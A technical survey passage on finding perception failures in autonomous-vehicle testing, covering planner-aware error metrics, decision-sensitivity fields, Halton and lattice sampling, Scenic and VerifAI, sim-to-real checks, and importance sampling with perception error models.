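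The size of a change in plan doesn't always match its danger, though. In an example from Li and Yang (2023), *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, one car safely makes a long detour around a phantom traffic cone, while another swerves only slightly and hits a real one. Li and Yang therefore measure how an error changes the planner's estimate of the value of each option. In another of their examples, perception places a roadside cone in the car's path. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 if the cone is in the way and none otherwise, and hard braking always carries a penalty of 5. Driving on is better by 5 with the cone in its true position but worse by 5 with the cone where the car perceives it, so the error reverses the decision. This method requires access to the planner's utility function, the formula by which it values outcomes, and many neural planners don't have one. *Task-Aware Risk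 Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* likewise rates a failure by the risk it poses to the planned motion, so even a large error scores low if it doesn't affect safety.

Experiments support the distinction between changing a plan and making it worse. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detectors at low and high resolution and scored the resulting driving decisions against the true scene. Higher resolution made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of the cases where it changed the score, depending on the data and the planner. In one image, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the system misjudged the bus's position and placed it in the car's path, so the car braked hard for no reason.

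It is less clear how well these scores predict crashes. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 detectors in a simulated car and counted collisions. The average distance between the paths planned from true and detected objects had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions. Average precision, a standard accuracy score that ignores the planner, did better at 0.90, and a version that gave more weight to nearby objects reached 0.955. However, the study used only one planner, and its path distance measured how much the plan changed, not how much worse it became. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found no significant correlation between path distance and how well they drove in closed loop. A score that included safety had a correlation of 0.90.

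### Inserting objects that are not there

These scores measure errors that have already occurred. An engineer can find out where an error would matter before one occurs by changing the scene and running the planner again. Earlier researchers removed objects one at a time, which fails when two objects have the same effect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that waits to turn left because two others are approaching. If either one is removed, the car still waits, so both appear irrelevant. Lusvarghi and colleagues instead start with an empty road, add one object and measure how far the planned path moves on average over the next five seconds. Both approaching cars are then found to be relevant, because each alone makes the turning car wait. They leave the effect that objects have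 on one another's relevance for later work.

Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert hypothetical objects into the scene that the car has detected so far. They want to save computing time by examining only parts of each camera image at high resolution. An object that the detector missed at low resolution leaves no detection to mark the place, but the planner can show where such an object would matter. For a scene S and a planner π, they define the decision-sensitivity field as

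Z(S) = {x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S)}

Here oₓ is a hypothetical object in state x, which includes its distance and sideways position. The field is the set of states in which one more object would change the planner's action. The main planner decelerates if the objects in its path require a deceleration of at least 1.0 m/s², brakes hard if they require at least 3.5 m/s², and otherwise keeps its speed. For a car travelling at 10 m/s and a stationary object, ignoring safety margins, the field extends 50 m ahead if the car is keeping its speed and 14 m if it is decelerating. If the car is already braking hard, the field is empty.

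An empty field doesn't mean that the action is right, since the car may be braking hard for a phantom. The program therefore also checks the "support", a set of detections that is enough to justify the current action. It examines the field and the support at high resolution, updates the scene and repeats this until it has nothing new to check. Cong and colleagues prove that the final action is exactly the one that the planner would choose after a high-resolution check of the whole image, under four conditions:

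1. If several objects would each leave the action unchanged, they also leave it unchanged together.
2. Removing detections outside the support doesn't change the action, even if one object from outside the field appears at the same time.
3. The detector finds the same objects in part of an image as it would in the whole image.
4. The checked parts contain every object in the final field that the detector would find in the whole image.

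A planner that adds up the danger from separate objects violates the first condition. If it brakes when the total reaches 1 and each pedestrian contributes 0.6, it brakes for two pedestrians but not for one. The first two conditions hold for systems in which braking depends only on the most urgent object, and for planners that choose among fixed paths and score each by its worst obstacle. The last two hold only approximately for real images.

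On three sets of driving data, the method led to the same action as the whole high-resolution image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels. Most frames require no braking, so the low-resolution image alone led to the same action in 79% to 93% of frames. The detector used on the whole image also makes mistakes. Judged against human labels, the method braked in 65% of the episodes that required it, compared with 68% for the whole image, but it also braked less often when it didn't need to. In Cong and colleagues' closed-loop test of 465 simulated drives, preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of drives with the method and 1.1% with the whole image, a difference of about three drives.

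A falsifier can use the field to find, with little computation, where a missed object would change the next action, but the field contains no information about what happens afterwards. All five starts in the braking table lie in the field, because a car that had been keeping its speed would brake for an obstacle at any of them. Two of those starts have a weight of zero, one because the radar will stop the car in time and the other because the car can't be stopped in time at all.

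### Measuring the effort to avoid a collision

The effort scores of Kaul and colleagues, which rated most detection errors as uncritical, don't involve a planner at all. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the deceleration required to avoid a collision is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv · t))

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. The score for the missed object is the highest value of a while the error lasts, and they call it critical from 4 m/s². For a phantom object, they multiply the average required deceleration by the duration of the error, which gives the speed that the car would lose for nothing. A phantom that lasted 12 seconds and called for gentle braking at 1.46 m/s² thus scored 17.5 m/s, almost twice as much as one that called for 6.4 m/s² but lasted 1.5 seconds.

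A third score gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. In one recording, the detector missed a car directly ahead for 19 seconds. The braking score reached its upper limit of 10 m/s², but the steering score was only about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have avoided the car if the next lane was free.

Applied to the braking table with no reaction time, the formula gives these values:

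| Start | Required deceleration | Weight at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 40 m | 2.8 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 m/s, 60 m | 3.3 m/s² | 0.2 |
| 20 m/s, 40 m | 5.0 m/s² | 1 |
| 26 m/s, 60 m | 5.6 m/s² | 0.8 |
| 22 m/s, 35 m | 6.9 m/s² | 0 |

The two measures roughly agree on the first four starts but disagree completely on the last, because the formula measures urgency and an unavoidable crash is as urgent as possible. The formula also leaves out the radar, so the first start scores almost as high as the second.

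The results depend heavily on which objects Kaul and colleagues count as possible collisions. Their main check includes any object that the car could reach if both moved within broad limits, and it found 2,946 critical missed objects in one data set. A stricter check, which projects a single path for each vehicle, left 47. The stricter check can miss collisions that occur because someone turns or changes speed, so the true number may be between 47 and 2,946 or outside that range.

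### Choosing a grade or a boundary

The methods differ most in what an engineer has to know about the controller:

| Method | Required from the controller or planner | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, Corso and colleagues | Its response to every possible report | Model of the system's motion, error model, cost |
| PKL, Philion and colleagues | Nothing, if a trained planner takes its place | Labelled recordings of driving |
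| Change in value, Li and Yang | Its utility function | True and perceived scenes |
| Sensitivity field, Cong and colleagues | Its action for any list of objects | A grid of hypothetical objects |
| Effort, Kaul and colleagues | Nothing | Labelled objects, collision check |

A method that needs less information is easier to apply early, before the controller exists, but its scores then describe a generic car. This can be an advantage when the planner changes. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) counts an object as relevant if any planner that meets minimum requirements would have to react to it, so the result stays valid for a new planner that meets them. In falsification, the controller is already fixed and available in the simulator, so it makes sense to use it.

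Grades are most useful when the region of uncertainty is large and the budget is small. Corso and colleagues had to choose which states to cover with 50 training examples, and a boundary would not have helped them choose among the states inside it. Grades also suit training, where the size of a penalty matters. A boundary is better for setting a requirement that a component either meets or fails. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) returns to a boundary for this purpose, using closed-loop simulations to find which levels of perception performance keep an aircraft safe.

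Discarding states because their grade is low is risky in a search. Even a very unlikely failure counts in falsification, whereas the weight at α = 0 depends on how often the detector is expected to fail. If the camera in the braking example missed only 1% of obstacles, the start at 20 m/s and 60 m would have a weight of 0.01, although two misses in a row would still cause a crash. A search can use the first step to choose which starts to keep, then use the weights to choose which of those to test first.

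## Second step: search the perception network inside the region

The region of uncertainty is a set of speeds and distances, but a perception network takes images as input. An engineer therefore has to turn each starting point into images that the car's camera could record there. Dreossi and colleagues do this with semantic parameters. These are a few quantities, such as distance or brightness, that a program uses to generate a test image.

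### From a distance to an image

Their scene is a desert highway with two lanes and one car on it. A program can change the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture. Each of these runs from 0 to 1, so every picture corresponds to a point a = (a₁, a₂, a₃) in a cube A. Two maps connect the cube with X̃, the set of images that this scene can produce:

γ: A → X̃ turns a point into an image

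α: X̃ → A turns an image back into its point

For example, γ(0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and γ(1, 1, 1) is a bright one with the car far away on the right. Because the program places the car, every image comes with the correct label, and nobody has to add one by hand.

The starting distance d determines a₂. The values Dreossi and colleagues report fit the rule a₂ = d/200, so 40 m becomes 0.2 and 56 m becomes 0.28. Since the braking system uses the camera only beyond 30 m and no run starts beyond 60 m, the relevant images form a slice of the cube with a₂ between 0.15 and 0.30. The first step did not involve sideways position or brightness, so the network search has to cover the full range of both within the slice.

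This search ignores speed, since a still image of a stationary obstacle looks the same at any speed. If the network makes an error at distance d, every speed v for which (v, d) lies in the region becomes a candidate. In the braking example from the first step, an error at 60 m gives candidates from 19.0 to 26.8 m/s, while an error at 31 m gives only those from 19.0 to 19.3 m/s.

In the original experiment, a person wrote the mapping between distances and images by hand, which is easy to get wrong. If the program draws the car too small, a car meant to be 40 m away may look like one at 80 m, and the network may miss it. Measuring the car's height in pixels exposes the mistake. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall should be 37.5 pixels tall at 40 m and 25 pixels at 60 m.

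A missing parameter is harder to notice. If the network fails on cars of a certain colour but the cube has no axis for colour, sampling more points will not reveal the failure. The usual symptom is that the network fails on recorded images whose distance, position and brightness fall in a part of the cube where the search found no errors.

### The sampling loop

Generating and classifying an image takes time, so Dreossi and colleagues don't try to cover the cube densely. They build an approximation that predicts the network's answer directly from a₁, a₂ and a₃. Write f for the network and f̃ for the approximation. The loop goes as follows:

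1. Draw some points from the cube, generate their images and record the network's label for each.
2. Interpolate between all the labelled points so far. This gives f̃, which predicts a label for every point in the cube.
3. Draw a fresh set of test points and label them with the network too.
4. Compute the share of test points on which f̃ and f disagree.
5. If the share is at most a chosen threshold ε, stop. Otherwise keep all the points from step 1 and add more.

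Suppose the network detects the car at a₁ = 0.4 and misses it at a₁ = 0.5, with everything else equal. If a detection counts as 1 and a miss as 0, linear interpolation puts the border at 0.45, though the real border could be anywhere between the two points. An engineer therefore uses f̃ to decide where to look, then generates the image and checks the network's actual output. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, but in Dreossi and colleagues' experience it always has.

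The error rate in step 4 measures how well the approximation predicts the network, so it can be low even if the network is always wrong. A low rate also doesn't rule out small pockets of errors. If a pocket fills 0.1% of the cube, 300 random test points will all miss it 74% of the time. Overlooking the pocket entirely raises the approximation's error rate by only 0.001. So when the loop stops, the broad outline of f̃ is probably right, but whether it includes small pockets depends on how the program chose its points.

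### Halton and lattice points

Independent random points crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others. With 1,000 of them, the chance that none lands in a given pocket filling 0.1% of the cube is 37%. Dreossi and colleagues instead use low-discrepancy sequences, which spread points more evenly. The discrepancy D of a set of points is the largest mismatch, over all boxes B inside the cube, between the share of points in the box and the box's volume:

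D = sup over B of | (points in B) / (all points) − volume(B) |

If a box contains no points, the first term is zero, so the box's volume can't be more than D. Every box with a volume above D therefore contains at least one point. If a group of errors fills such a box, the search is certain to hit at least one of them, however isolated the group is from other errors.

Each coordinate of a Halton sequence comes from writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a prime base, reversing their digits and putting them after the point. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. Each coordinate uses a different prime.

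| Number | In base 2 | Reversed | Base 2 value | Base 3 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 0.625 | 0.778 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 0.375 | 0.222 |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 0.875 | 0.556 |

In base 2, the first point splits the interval in half, the next two split the halves, and the next four split the quarters. An engineer can stop after any number of points and still cover the interval fairly evenly.

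A lattice sequence needs the total number of points m in advance. In three dimensions, its i-th point is

(i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂})

where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the braces mean that only the part after the decimal point counts. With √2, √3 and m = 1,000, the first three points are (0.001, 0.414, 0.732), (0.002, 0.828, 0.464) and (0.003, 0.243, 0.196).

An ordinary grid also looks evenly spaced, but a grid of 1,000 points has only ten different values on each axis. If the network fails only in a brightness band 0.05 wide, the band can fit between two grid values, in which case every test will pass. About 50 of 1,000 lattice points would fall inside the band.

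Halton points work less well with many parameters. The seventh and eighth dimensions use the primes 17 and 19, so their first 16 points are (1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19) and so on, which all lie on a straight line. A standard remedy is to shuffle the digits, which breaks up the line.

### AlexNet and Inception-v3 on the highway

Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on two image classifiers, AlexNet from 2012 and Inception-v3 from 2015. Both had been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, rather than on this highway scene. The sampling used 1,000 lattice points from the cube. On 300 random test points, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 26 (8.7%) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (17.3%). Inception-v3 was still better at detecting the car, but its errors were harder to predict from neighbouring points.

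AlexNet mostly detected the car when it was in one of the lanes and tended to miss it in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained too few pictures of cars in that position. For Inception-v3, lattice sampling found a single error, at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), surrounded by correct answers.

That error was irrelevant. Its distance is 4.88 m, where the braking system uses radar instead of the camera, so the same starting speeds led to a crash with or without the error. The sampling covered the whole cube, so only about 150 of the 1,000 points fell into the slice between 30 and 60 m. Sampling all 1,000 points from that slice would have put nearly seven times as many there.

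### Back in the closed loop

The third step puts the network back into the simulated car. The car's braking system moves between four modes, from "safe" through "warning" and "braking" to "collision mitigation", depending on the time left before a collision and other measures. For obstacles more than 30 m away, it enters the warning mode only if the camera detects them.

Dreossi and colleagues started with a candidate from the region, 25 mph and 40 m, which fixes a₂ at 0.2. At a brightness of 0.2, the approximation predicted that AlexNet would miss a car with a₁ between 0.4 and 0.5. They therefore generated γ(0.5, 0.2, 0.2) and ran Breach, a temporal logic falsifier, on the full model with that start and that picture. They report six such candidates:

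| Start | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 mph, 45 m | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 mph, 56 m | −24.38 | Crash |
| 28 mph, 50 m | 9.93 | Safe |
| 24 mph, 35 m | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 mph, 45 m | 7.67 | Safe |

The values are distances in metres, so in the safe runs the car stops 7 to 10 m short of the obstacle, and in the unsafe runs it ends up about 24 m past it.

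A control test supports the claim that AlexNet's error caused the crashes. Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle sideways in two of the failures, to a position where the approximation predicted a correct answer, and kept speed, distance and brightness the same. The value rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in the run starting at 27 mph and 45 m, and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the run starting at 31 mph and 56 m.

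The six candidates are chosen examples, and the paper doesn't report how many were tried, so three crashes out of six is not a failure rate. The crashes also depend on the rest of the simulated car. At the three speeds that led to crashes, a car needs to brake at only 2.1 to 3.2 m/s² to stop within the radar's 30 m, which ordinary brakes can easily do. The simulated system must have braked late or weakly even after the radar had detected the obstacle. A better controller might have made all six errors harmless.

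A second case study, in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, skipped the first step. The car follows a fixed route and brakes when a small network detects a cow. Dreossi and colleagues trained the network on 800 road images, and it classified 95% of another 200 correctly. They then varied three parameters: the cow's sideways position (by up to 4 m either way), its rotation, and the strength of red in the image. They sampled the cube formed by these parameters with both a Halton sequence and a grid. Both methods found a cluster of errors in the same corner of the cube, but only one also found an isolated error elsewhere.

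When the car was simulated with the misclassified images, most runs ended in a collision with the cow. This is unsurprising, because the system has no radar as a backup. Without the first step, however, running the full simulation is the only way to tell which errors could cause a collision.

### When a candidate proves safe

Dreossi and colleagues leave open how to revise the region after a safe run. Deleting the starting point is risky, because a safe run shows only that one error did no harm. In the worked braking example, the start at 20 m/s and 60 m leaves 1.3 seconds to spare, so a half-second error is harmless but a two-second error causes a crash. If the engineer deletes this start after testing only the half-second error, the search will miss that crash.

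It is safer to delete only the combination of start and error, and to use the reason the outcome was safe to guide the next search. In this example, the program would next look for conditions under which the network misses the obstacle all the way from 60 m to about 33 m.

If a revision removes too many starts, later rounds do not reveal the mistake, because they no longer test those starts. An engineer can check by running a few full simulations from the deleted starts, using several different images for each. A crash in any of them means the revision was wrong.

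### Describing scenes in code

A cube with three axes is enough for one car on an empty highway. For real traffic, engineers now usually describe the scene in a programming language made for the purpose. The best known in research is Scenic, in which a short program defines a whole family of scenes and the probability of each. The worked braking example looks roughly like this:

```
v = Range(0, 30)
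d = Range(30, 60)
ego = new Car on road, with speed v
obstacle = new Car ahead of ego by d
require 30 < v**2 / 12 <= d
```

The first two lines set the ranges for speed and distance. The next two place the test car at a random point on the road and the obstacle in front of it. The last line requires each scene to fall inside the region of uncertainty found in the first step. Scenic draws values at random and discards those that break this requirement. Only 14% of the draws pass here, and a tighter requirement can make the program very slow to produce each scene.

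*ScenicRules* (2026) notes that Scenic works with widely used driving simulators such as CARLA and MetaDrive. The industry has its own standard, OpenSCENARIO. According to *VAST* (2026), the 1.x versions of OpenSCENARIO describe one exact scenario at a time and version 2.0 added constraints, whereas Scenic was built around probability distributions from the start. This makes Scenic more convenient for searching over parameters, though a company that already has a library of OpenSCENARIO files may prefer to keep them.

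VerifAI, an open-source toolkit introduced in *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), selects which of the scenes described in Scenic to try. It runs the search on a connected simulator and records each failure in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per parameter. Both tools are still in use. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) builds on them to estimate how often a driving policy obeys a rule on routes of straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts.

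### Passive and active samplers

VerifAI offers passive samplers, such as uniform random sampling and Halton sequences, which ignore the results of earlier runs, and active samplers, such as Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy sampling, which use them. Cross-entropy sampling shifts its draws towards the parameter values with the worst scores so far.

In one of the toolkit's first tests, an active sampler searched for failures in a scene where a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road. A network estimates the distance to the cones, and the test car should begin to change lanes when they are less than 15 m away. The sampler could vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network fails to detect the cones when the car behind them is orange, so the test car changes lanes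 too late and crashes. VerifAI simulated the complete system every time in this test, without a separate network search, but the choice of parameters still mattered, because the sampler could not have found this failure without varying the car's colour.

Active samplers tend to return many versions of the same failure, so Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues recommend passive samplers when diversity is the aim, for example to collect new training images. If 50 rows of the error table have nearly the same values in every column, the sampler has found one failure 50 times. It makes sense to sample the whole slice with a Halton sequence first, then start an active search from several different errors.

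An active sampler needs a graded score to guide its search, just as a falsifier needs a robustness value, and a plain "car" or "no car" output doesn't provide one. Most networks also output a confidence, which can serve as the score. The search may still find errors that don't affect the car's safety, such as one at 4.88 m, unless the engineer limits the search to the region.

### Rendered images and real ones

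A network may fail on a generated image for reasons that don't exist on any road. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists the main differences between synthetic and real images: object appearance, environmental conditions, sensor characteristics, background complexity and scene composition. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. They also pointed out that a simulator can be good enough for testing a planner but not for testing perception. Since the first step of compositional falsification needs no images, an engineer can run it in a simple, fast simulator and use the realistic one only for the network.

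The difference can mislead in both directions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't occur in reality, from false confidence, where the simulation misses failures that do. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found both when they tested two driving systems with a small physical vehicle on an indoor track. One system detected obstacles with a laser depth sensor, and the other steered directly from camera images. They also tested mixed reality, in which the real vehicle drives while a computer adds virtual objects to its real sensor data.

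| System and track | Failures in simulation | In mixed reality | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The failures in the first row disappeared when the planner received the true positions of the obstacles, so perception had caused them. The numbers are small and come from a model-sized car, but they suggest that mixed reality is a good way to recheck an error from the network search without risking a collision with a real obstacle.

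Results were somewhat better in full-sized tests. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to simulate a car running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 as it turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. In 2% of 1,294 simulated tests, the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's. The team then repeated seven chosen tests with a real car and a dummy on a closed track. Five of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track (93.3%).

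Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and only one to perception. In that last run, the car's perception missed the dummy for at least a second, and the car then hit it. Few people check their results on a track because it takes so much work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs.

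Their simulations weren't exactly repeatable either. Five runs with identical settings produced different paths. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. As with noisy baseline runs in the first step, an engineer therefore has to replay each candidate several times, here both with and without the perception error.

### Looking for the same scene in real data

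An easier check is to look for real images that match the scene in which the network failed. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, wrote a program that takes a Scenic description and a set of labelled images and returns every image whose labels fit the description. The engineer then runs the network on those images. If it fails on them too, the error is probably real. Otherwise, the error is more likely an artifact of the generated image.

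They tested it on 700 images from nuScenes, a public set of driving data, and compared its results with those of three people. For pedestrians in an intersection, the program returned 58 images and the people agreed on 42. Of the 16 extra images, eight were matches the people had overlooked, and eight were false matches caused by incorrect labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the road who was really on the pavement. An engineer can catch these errors by looking at the returned images. For a car cutting in from the right, neither the program nor the people found a match. In that case the check can't confirm or refute the simulated failure, but the engineer learns which scenes to record next.

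The check also can't account for any parameter missing from the labels. The nuScenes labels in this test gave each object's position, heading and type, but not the image's brightness. If AlexNet misses a car in the middle of the road only when the image is dark, a search by position would return mostly daylight images, and the network might detect the car in all of them. The engineer would then dismiss a real error as an artefact. Sorting the matching images by brightness first is better and takes a few lines of code.

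### One image or a sequence

In the original experiment, each candidate consists of a start and a single picture, but a car takes many pictures on its way to an obstacle. Suppose the car in the worked example takes one every tenth of a second and keeps braking once it detects the obstacle. From 20 m/s and 60 m, it takes pictures at 60 m, 58 m, 56 m and so on. It crashes only if the network misses the obstacle in all of the first 14 pictures, from 60 m down to 34 m.

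Because the camera is moving toward the obstacle, an error that occurs at only one distance ends almost immediately. This makes isolated errors, which low-discrepancy sampling is particularly good at finding, less dangerous. AlexNet's errors on cars in the middle of the road are more dangerous, because an obstacle in the middle stays there as the camera approaches.

The original sampling was too coarse to show whether a lone error among correct answers lasts for one image or for 20 m of driving. With 1,000 points in the cube, neighbouring points are about 0.1 apart, which corresponds to 20 m of distance. To find out, an engineer can hold sideways position and brightness fixed and generate an image every 2 m between 60 and 30 m. These 16 images show how long the error lasts, which the engineer can compare with the time the car has to spare. Perception software that combines several images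 over time needs such a sequence in any case, because a single image isn't the input it would get on the road.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search of real data from single images to videos. Its program returns a video only if the vehicles behave as the Scenic program describes for a chosen number of consecutive time steps. If that number is too small, the program returns many videos that lack the behavior of interest. For example, with one time step, a scenario in which a car approaches a parked vehicle and then changes lanes would match any video of a car driving behind a parked vehicle, even if it never changes lanes. If the number is too large, the program returns too few videos, because the nuScenes clips last only 20 seconds.

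A recording can confirm that the network makes the error, but not that the error causes a crash, because the images depend on what the original driver did. If that driver braked at 50 m, the later frames show a slow approach, whereas a car that missed the obstacle would have continued at full speed. Several studies in Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues' review found that tests on fixed data and closed-loop tests can differ in which inputs cause failures, and the recording's dependence on the original driver is one reason for this.

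## Searching over perception errors without images

An engineer can also do the second step without images. A small program takes the true state from the simulator, alters it as a faulty perception module would, and passes the result to the controller. M− also works this way, but it is wrong all the time. Here the engineer searches for the errors that cause a crash, varying which object perception misses or misplaces, when, and for how long.

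Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that a simulation doesn't need realistic pictures if its simulated perception errs in the same situations as the real one. Leaving out the pictures means each simulation needs about a tenth of the computation. But any crash found this way must then be checked against the real network, which may never make the error that caused it.

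### Training an error model on real mistakes

The program that alters the state is a perception error model, like the one behind Corso and colleagues' weights. Here it takes the list of objects actually present and returns a list with some of them missing or slightly out of place. Engineers train it on the mistakes a real detector makes on real images.

Innes and Ramamoorthy modelled YOLO-v3, an object detector from 2018, using KITTI, a public collection of labelled street images:

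1. Run the detector on the images.
2. Match each labelled vehicle to the closest detection, and record a hit or a miss.
3. Describe each vehicle by a few quantities that could affect detection. They used 14 numbers for its type, position and orientation and for how much of it is hidden.
4. Train a small network to predict the probability of a hit from these numbers.

The model was trained on 37,498 vehicles. Given one vehicle that YOLO detected and one that it missed, the model assigns the higher probability of detection to the detected one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the 14 numbers leave out much of what causes a miss. Innes and Ramamoorthy mention weather, time of day and reflections from the road as likely factors. Their model also never reports an object that isn't there, because it can only report or omit real ones.

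A richer model comes from Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*. They replayed the 1,000 recorded scenes of nuScenes through the perception software of Baidu's Apollo and compared its output with the labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones, each 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination they estimated seven numbers. Five describe the errors in distance and direction when Apollo detects an object. The other two give the probability of a detection now, depending on whether Apollo detected or missed the same object one step earlier. These two come from counting. For example:

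P(miss after a miss) = (misses followed by a miss) / (misses followed by a miss or a hit)

For zones with little data, the model also uses data from neighbouring zones. The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so the model can't distinguish a miss that lasts one image from one that lasts almost a second.

Piazzoni and colleagues then used the models to run Apollo in a simulator, 500 times for each combination of sensors and scenario. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model, but in none with the models that included lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that Apollo didn't predict the collision. A model of only detections and misses would not have revealed this danger.

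### Importance sampling

The simplest way to search with an error model is to draw errors from it at random and count the crashes. If k of N runs crash, the estimated probability of a crash is k/N. If the true probability is μ, the relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(Nμ), so measuring a one-in-a-million crash probability to within 1% takes 10 billion runs.

Importance sampling produces rare events more often and then corrects for having done so. The program draws errors from a different distribution q, called the proposal, under which crashes are common. It then multiplies each crash by a weight, the probability of that run under the original error model p divided by its probability under q:

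μ̂ = (1/N) Σ over i of 1[run i crashes] · p(τᵢ) / q(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the i-th run, and 1[…] equals 1 if it crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that perception is the only source of chance, so the weight is a product with one factor per image:

p(τ) / q(τ) = Π over t of p(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at image t and aₜ is the hit or miss.

Suppose a car takes three images and crashes only if it misses the obstacle in all of them, with a 1% chance of a miss each time. The true crash probability is 10⁻⁶. Under a proposal that raises the chance of each miss to 50%, one run in eight crashes, and each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. The average over all runs is then 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability. With 100 runs, the estimate is typically off by about a quarter, whereas plain sampling would almost certainly find no crash and return zero.

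A poor proposal can still give a useless estimate. If it also causes misses where they are harmless, each harmless miss makes the run less likely under p. The simulations then produce many crashes that are very improbable under p and hardly any that could realistically happen. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore have the program learn its proposal, using only the distance to the car ahead as input. In each of ten rounds, the program simulates 100 runs, sorts them by robustness value, and adjusts the proposal to make runs like the worst few more likely. The first rounds may contain no crashes, so the program starts by targeting close calls and moves the target closer to a crash in later rounds.

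The weights in these rounds differ so much that a few runs would dominate the learning. To prevent this, the program raises each weight to the power 0.1, which turns a ratio of 10²⁰ into a ratio of 100. The final estimate uses the original weights.

### Zero crashes in 10,000 runs, or 52 in 100

The test case is a simulated car following another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The car in front stops abruptly, and the following car makes an emergency stop if its perception system reports an obstacle within 10 metres. Each run lasts five seconds at 20 images a second and counts as a crash if the distance between the cars falls below 2 metres.

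| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses half of all obstacles | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned proposal | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Like the original error model, the learned proposal detects the car ahead 98% to 99.9% of the time at distances where a miss is harmless. It detects the car less often only where failing to brake would cause a crash. Its 100 runs don't include the roughly 1,000 needed to learn it, but the total is still far below 10,000. The proposal that misses half the time crashed more often, yet its estimate is lower by a factor of about 10²⁹, because nearly all of its crashes involve long strings of misses that weren't needed to cause the crash.

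The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is rough. Its standard error over ten repetitions was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody could run enough plain simulations to check it. Falsification needs only one crash, not this estimate, but the weights still help because they show which of the 52 crashes are most probable under the error model and so worth checking first.

### Misses that persist from image to image

A probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ would mean one crash in 200 trillion such emergencies. Figures this small come from multiplying the chances of a miss in many separate images. In an example from Innes and Ramamoorthy, a detector is 99% accurate, and a crash happens only if it misses an obstacle for one second, or 20 images in a row. The probability of that is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

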